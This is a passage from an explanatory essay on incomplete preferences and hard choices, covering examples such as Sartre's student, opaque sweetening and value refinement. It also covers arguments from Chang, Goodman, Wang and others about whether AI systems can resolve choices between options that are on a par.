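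The rule can fail when he can't foresee his later options. If the Free French unexpectedly turn him away after he has given up A+, every remaining way of staying may be worse than A+, in which case the rule forbids them all. *There are no coherence theorems* attributes such losses to his ignorance. That seems fair, but he would need another rule to decide what to do next.

The rule also requires memory, because whether a system is allowed to choose A depends on whether it previously rejected A+. A read-out that receives only the vectors for A and B therefore cannot follow the rule.

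### Does the rule complete the ranking?

After the student gives up A+ for B, he refuses to switch to A, as if he preferred joining to staying. With enough such refusals, he might behave like someone with a complete ranking.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to allow the swap he blocks some of the time, at rates that leave them with anchovy as often as before. They will then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. The argument applies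 wherever the small-improvement pattern appears, because joining is unranked against A and A+ just as anchovy is unranked against mushroom and pepperoni.

But the pair lose out only because they refuse any swap unless both prefer it. Under the rule about options already turned down, they could swap mushroom for anchovy and later anchovy for pepperoni, and could never go back to mushroom. They can make this improvement without ranking anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their traders ignore the future when they swap pizzas but consider it when they sign the contract.

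*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies a similar rule to whole plans. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan and may follow any of the rest. The two choices described earlier allow four plans, with totals of (9, 0), (5, 5), (4, 4) and (0, 9). The agent discards only (4, 4), which is worse than (5, 5), so it avoids the waste without settling on a rate in advance. The paper proves that such agents avoid these losses under fairly general conditions, even when outcomes are uncertain.

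*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that agents who follow its rule do not end up with complete preferences. A mule that cannot rank hay against water may set off towards the hay. Its destination is then predictable, but that does not show that it preferred hay. If unforeseen options appear, some gaps in the agent's preferences may close in practice, but the essay proves a permanent limit on how many. A commenter on the essay objects that the rule merely "frontloads" the problem, because the agent in effect completes its ranking at the first step.

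The four plans suggest that the commenter is partly right. Each permissible plan is best under some weight on devotion: (9, 0) if the weight is above 5/9, (0, 9) if it is below 4/9, and (5, 5) in between. A sceptic who sees only what the agent did can therefore fit an exchange rate to it. But the sceptic could not have predicted that rate, and the choices of another agent with the same values might fit a different one. The fitted rate is enough to summarise one agent's past choices, but it would be a poor basis for advising someone else, because the other two permissible plans would count as mistakes.

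### Which options may an agent pick?

The usual rule of rational choice is to take an optimal option, one at least as good as every alternative. When the best candidates are unranked against each other, there may be no optimal option. The economist Amartya Sen recommended a weaker rule, maximality, which requires only that no alternative is better than the chosen option. The student may therefore take A+ or B, but not A, because A+ is better than A.

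The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that counts an option as admissible only if it is best under at least one permissible weighting. He then let agents use second-order values to choose among the admissible options (London and Mohseni, 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). For example, the student might use caution and pick whichever option he could more easily reverse.

The two rules can disagree about compromises. Suppose the student considers only A, B and C = (5.8, 4.8), which is to live near his mother and work part-time for a local resistance group:

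| Option | Weight on devotion 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (9, 2) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| B = (3, 8) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| C = (5.8, 4.8) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

C beats A at one end of the range and B at the other, so neither is better than C under every weight, which makes C maximal. But C does not rank first under any weight, so Levi's rule excludes it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the choice arises. An agency that faced it every week could alternate between A and B for an average of (6, 5), which is higher than C on both values. The student chooses only once, so he cannot get that average, and a compromise seems a sensible response to being torn.

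### A dollar in a closed box

Averages also cause trouble in a puzzle that Caspar Hare introduced in *Take the Sugar* (2010), known as opaque sweetening. Suppose a fair coin has determined which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box:

| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Egg and $1 | Album |
| Tails | Album and $1 | Egg |

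Hare argues that you should take the left box. Either box gives you an even chance of the egg or the album, and the left one adds a dollar whichever you get. If the egg is (9, 2), the album is (3, 8) and a dollar adds 0.1 to each number, the left box averages (6.1, 5.1) and the right box (6, 5). The independence assumption behind Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem supports Hare, since it implies that improving one prize in a lottery improves the lottery. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines another principle that supports him, Stochastic Dominance, which can require you to prefer one gamble to another because of the chances they give.

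Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, and separately Miriam Schoenfield, argue that you may take either box. You know before opening them that, however the coin landed, you do not prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right, because an extra dollar is not enough to make you prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. A friend who shared your preferences and had looked inside both boxes would not advise you to take the left one.

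The vectors are the same on both views. A read-out that averages each box and then compares the averages ranks the left box higher, while one that compares the boxes separately for heads and for tails doesn't rank them. Repeating the choice supports Hare's view, because someone who always takes the left box will be $100 richer after 100 rounds, with about as many eggs and albums as someone who always takes the right. An automated system that makes many such choices should therefore take the dollar, but for a single choice, the thought about the friend is hard to dismiss.

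### Commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should leave hard choices to people, and she supports this with a claim about arbitrary picking. She holds that if options are incomparable, or their ranking is uncertain or indeterminate, nothing about how they relate rules out tossing a coin. If they are on a par, that relation never makes tossing a coin permissible. A machine would then have to distinguish parity from incomparability to determine whether it could toss a coin, and a range of complete rankings cannot represent that difference.

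People can instead commit to an option. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports an example from a talk Chang gave in February 2025. Tom, Dick and Harry may be on a par as partners, but by committing to Harry you make him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you only drift into a relationship with Harry, he remains on a par with the others. A machine might predict that you would commit to Harry, but on Chang's view only your actual commitment creates the new reason to spend your life with him.

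Chang's project at Oxford, the Parity Model, applies this idea to software. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment example in which a system compares candidates and flags a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most in this case, and its answer also shapes the algorithm's later decisions. The team is also prototyping an app that would help people identify their own hard choices and consider possible commitments. The project is a one-year study with simplified models, so it is far from showing that such a system would work in a real company.

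*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory, that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces every outcome to one number, and options on a par have no such numbers. A machine could not learn the missing numbers by watching people either, because a person may form the preference only when choosing. Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three common conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman infers that some definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one.

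The proof shows only that the conditions conflict. One of them could still be more important than the others in hiring, just as preventing harm is more important than returning a borrowed weapon. The argument about objective functions is also too broad, because a read-out with several scales can leave options unranked. The argument is strongest against systems that maximise a single reward.

### Can a machine resolve a hard choice?

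In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang grants that a future system might recognise hard choices, but thinks it would then face the "Resolution Problem". Resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. Neither tossing a coin nor applying a fixed set of weights does this. People can reconsider what they want, and Sartre's student would partly remake himself by doing so. Wang assumes without proof that AI agents cannot change their objectives with this kind of autonomy. Some systems modify their own rewards, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes.

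Wang is unsure whether anyone should try to solve the problem. An agent that could revise its objectives might adopt dangerous ones, and its decisions would be harder to explain. But when an agent settles a hard choice by tossing a coin, what it does no longer depends on its internal state. So if an AI agent could ever be accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve that choice itself.

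In a 2025 article, *Apples and oranges*, Allan McCay argues that legal work often involves conflicts between values such as justice and efficiency, which could slow its automation without stopping it. A system that excelled at other tasks but could not resolve such conflicts rationally would be only "superishintelligent". LSJ's *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams* gives the example of criminal sentencing, where a system could copy the weights implicit in judges' past decisions but might do badly on a case unlike the earlier ones.

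This forecast assumes that people respond to such conflicts rationally and that machines cannot. In *An incommensurability benchmark*, McCay allows that models may improve and suggests a test to track their progress. Such a test would be hard to score, because if two sentences cannot be ranked, a model that picks the same one as the judge has shown only that it can imitate the judge.

### Choices too fast for people

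Chang's proposal also needs people to be available. Wang points out that driving may involve many hard choices, and that a car that handed each one to its driver would be pointless and dangerous. Automated trading and some medical and military systems raise the same problem. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, imagine a delivery robot that stops and phones its user whenever it meets a hard choice. The user can then commit, but the robot is no longer fully autonomous.

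Designers could try to commit in advance by programming the robot always to choose P over R. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that the robot would not recognise the choice as hard, and that it might still face a new hard choice between P and a slightly improved R+. They also doubt that designers have the authority to make such commitments for others, just as nobody can decide beforehand what a meeting will decide. Robots have no such authority either. As a simpler approach, Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest treating all the options in a hard choice as good enough, tossing a coin and moving on.

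Organ allocation offers an alternative to flipping a coin. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers in the United States. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients more equal access, but takes longer and puts the organs at greater risk. The researchers ruled out the policies that another policy dominated and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once they choose, an algorithm can rank the patients whenever a liver arrives.

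A policy of this kind imposes an exchange rate on every patient, and a tiny difference between two patients can decide who gets the liver. But policymakers can debate the rate openly and revise it, and a public body has a better claim to set it than a robot's programmer.

### Looking for a better option

Sometimes an agent can avoid the tradeoff by describing its options in more detail. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and dividing it seems to leave each with less. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they value.

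London and Mohseni call this value refinement and prove that it can also help one person with two values. The person splits an option into more specific versions. The theorem assumes that the option's current score on each value equals the average score the person expects after the split, so it doesn't assume that splitting raises scores on average. If the person's uncertainty allows for a version that dominates every alternative, refinement has some chance of finding it. Such a version is best however the two values are weighted, so the person doesn't need an exchange rate between them.

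Suppose the student thinks that, if he stays, there is one chance in four that he will work for a resistance group nearby. Two ways of splitting A = (9, 2) both preserve its average:

| | Staying and helping the group (1 in 4) | Staying quietly (3 in 4) |
|---|---|---|
| His work does not affect his mother | (9, 8) | (9, 0) |
| His work puts his mother at risk | (6, 8) | (10, 0) |

In the first case, helping the group is as good as joining for resistance, much better for devotion, and also better than staying quietly. The original conflict existed only because the vector for "staying" averaged two very different lives. In the second case, helping the group still beats joining, but staying quietly is better for his mother, so he has ruled out England but faces a new hard choice at home between helping the group and staying quietly.

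The theorem guarantees only some chance of success, which may be tiny. Refinement takes time, and London and Mohseni show that when its benefits diminish, an agent should stop once the drawbacks of the next step outweigh its likely benefit. The student can spend an evening on refinement, but a car about to hit something doesn't have that long. More time would not help Sophie, because the guard has made sure that no version of either option saves both children.
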